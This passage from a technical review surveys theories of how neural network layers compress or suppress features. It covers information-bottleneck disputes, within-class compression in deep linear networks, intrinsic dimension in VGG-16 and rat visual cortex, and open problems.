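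The dispute continued after 2019. Chelombiev, Houghton and O'Donnell (2019), in *Adaptive Estimators Show Information Compression in Deep Neural Networks*, found compression without saturating activation functions, though the amount varied greatly with the initial weights. According to *Layer-wise Input Recoverability in Deep Neural Networks*, Gabrié and colleagues also observed it in ReLU networks when the task included irrelevant information. *A Generalized Information Bottleneck Theory of Deep Learning* (2025) accepts the objection that the compression in tanh networks was not a real information-theoretic effect. *Information Plane Analysis of Binary Neural Networks* (2026) treats many earlier analyses as unreliable and studies networks whose activations are only 0 or 1, where mutual information is finite. Even in these networks, compression was not necessarily accompanied by better generalization.

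The binned estimates may still have measured clustering, the tendency of activation vectors to bunch together. *Lecture notes on Physics Informed Neural Networks, Neural Operators, and their applications* (2026) describes later work showing that these estimates can track it. Clustering makes the differences within a cluster small without necessarily destroying information.

### How layers shrink the variation within a class

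Clustering has a precise theory in deep linear networks, which have many layers but no activation functions. Wang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Deep Representation Learning via Layerwise Feature Compression and Discrimination*, measure it at layer l by

C_l = (variance within classes) / (variance between class averages).

They prove that each layer multiplies C_l by roughly ε²/n^(1/L), where n is the number of training examples per class, L is the number of layers and ε reflects the scale of the initial weights. With six layers, 100 examples per class and ε = 0.3, each hidden layer reduces C_l to about 4% of its previous value. Because C_l is a ratio of squared differences, five hidden layers make differences within a class about 2,800 times smaller relative to the differences between classes.

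The formula follows from how training changes each layer's weights. To produce the right outputs, the network has to amplify the directions that distinguish the classes, and every layer amplifies them by the same factor, which is 1.47 in the example. Training barely changes how the weights act on almost all other directions, so each layer still multiplies those by 0.3, as it did before training.

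In absolute terms, training leaves most of the variation within a class as large as it was before, but makes the differences between classes much larger. The theorem therefore explains why a non-target feature such as slant becomes weak relative to the class differences near the output, but a weak feature can still be readable.

The proof also requires squared-error loss, nearly perpendicular inputs and at least as many input dimensions as training examples. But linear layers seem to resemble the later layers of ordinary networks. On CIFAR-10, Wang and colleagues compared a network of eight ReLU layers with one of three ReLU layers followed by five linear ones. In both, the first few layers made the training classes almost perfectly separable, and the remaining layers compressed them similarly. With enough depth, this compression leads towards neural collapse.

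### Why dimension first rises and then falls

Intrinsic dimension is the number of coordinates needed to describe how the activation vectors vary, even if they lie on a curved surface. Photographs of an object that only rotates have an intrinsic dimension of one, however many pixels change. In many image networks, the intrinsic dimension of the activations first rises from layer to layer, whereas it would fall throughout if the layers steadily shrank everything except the class.

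One explanation is that early layers spread the inputs out so that the classes become linearly separable, and later layers then discard the extra dimensions. In *Prune and distill*, Muratore, Tafazoli and colleagues (2022) examined another conjecture, that the rise in dimension comes from removing simple properties such as brightness and contrast. Removing brightness can raise the dimension because, when brightness accounts for most of the variation, the images differ mainly along one line. Suppose brightness has a variance of 100 and 50 other features have a variance of 1 each. A common measure of effective dimension, the squared sum of the variances divided by the sum of their squares, is 2.2 with brightness and 50 without it.

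Muratore and colleagues tested this in two ways. They first analyzed recordings from four areas of the rat visual system, where earlier work had found that information about brightness and contrast declines from one area to the next. Intrinsic dimension rose over the first three areas and fell in the last. They also measured how much information single units in VGG-16 carry about several properties, both after training on ImageNet and with random weights.

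Brightness had already become much harder to read in the first trained layer. Making an image uniformly brighter adds the same amount to each of the nine pixels under a filter, so the filter's output changes by that amount times the sum of its weights. In trained filters, positive and negative weights nearly cancel, so the output barely changes. In random filters of this size, the weights often don't cancel, so the output does change. If the weights of every first-layer filter summed to exactly zero, all later layers would lose the image's overall brightness, except for traces at the border. This is the most concrete mechanism so far by which learning a useful feature, such as an edge, removes a simpler one.

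Contrast took longer to disappear. Training raised it above the untrained level in the early layers, with a peak at the third, and pushed it below that level in the late ones. Edge orientation peaked at the fifth layer and also ended below the untrained level. To find out whether the architecture caused these falls, Muratore and colleagues kept the trained weights up to a certain layer and used random weights after it. Contrast then increased through the random convolutional layers, so training must cause its fall. Orientation still dropped considerably, though not as far as in the fully trained network, so the architecture causes part of its fall.

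Muratore and colleagues suggest that a network needs contrast to detect edges and edges to detect shapes, and that each feature becomes useless or harmful once the network has computed the next. Their results show features being enhanced and then suppressed, but only in single units. Jaffe and colleagues found that a whole layer can retain a feature that its individual units carry only weakly.

### Separation in the middle of a network

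A lemma in *The Linear Centroids Hypothesis* (Walker, Humayun and colleagues, 2026) shows that a ReLU network can linearly separate two sets of inputs at a middle layer and still not distinguish them at the output. The proof gives an example in which a later layer has a negative bias large enough that ReLU sets all its activations to zero, so both sets end up at the same point. The lemma shows that later layers can merge the two sets, but it doesn't explain why training would lead them to do so.

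Training often does not weaken a feature. Walker and colleagues trained networks on coloured pictures of clothing and varied how closely the colour matched the type of garment. Probes on the activations could read the colour even when it was random and useless for the task. They also fitted probes to numbers that describe how strongly the network's outputs respond to changes in each input. These probes could read the colour only to the extent that it was relevant, so the networks had kept the irrelevant colour information but ignored it.

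### Findings without a theory

The redundant image pairs remain the hardest result to explain. When colour and shape compete, gradient starvation would leave shape at its untrained level, not below it. A deep linear network would amplify shape somewhat, because each class has its own shape. Interference with other outputs could weaken a feature, but Samanta and colleagues derived this effect for a feature unrelated to the others.

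There is also no theory that predicts how readability depends on predictivity. By the calculation above, a partly reliable feature should contribute more to the output as its correlation with the label increases. Using probes, Hermann and Lampinen instead found roughly constant suppression over most of the range, with a slight gain in readability only at the strongest correlation. Contribution and readability are different quantities, and a theory connecting them would have to describe the hidden layers as well as the output.

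Their XOR task also lies outside the 2026 theorem, which assumes a perfectly reliable XOR and unlimited examples. With two noisy features that err independently, the best classifier adds up the evidence from both, so learning the XOR should not reduce the easy feature's contribution. Yet in their training curve, the easy feature became less readable as the network came to rely more on the XOR.

There is also no theory that predicts at which layer the tunnel begins in a real image classifier. The XOR theorem covers only one hidden layer, and in the linear theorem every layer compresses at about the same rate. The linear theorem does suggest why training on more classes helps, since each class adds a direction that the layers amplify. But it also implies that more examples per class strengthen compression, and in Harun and colleagues' experiments the number of examples per class had much less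 influence than the number of classes.

Finally, there is still only a verbal explanation for features that rise and then fall, such as the flankers' direction in Jaffe and colleagues' networks. There is no equation for how much of these by-products the later layers will remove.
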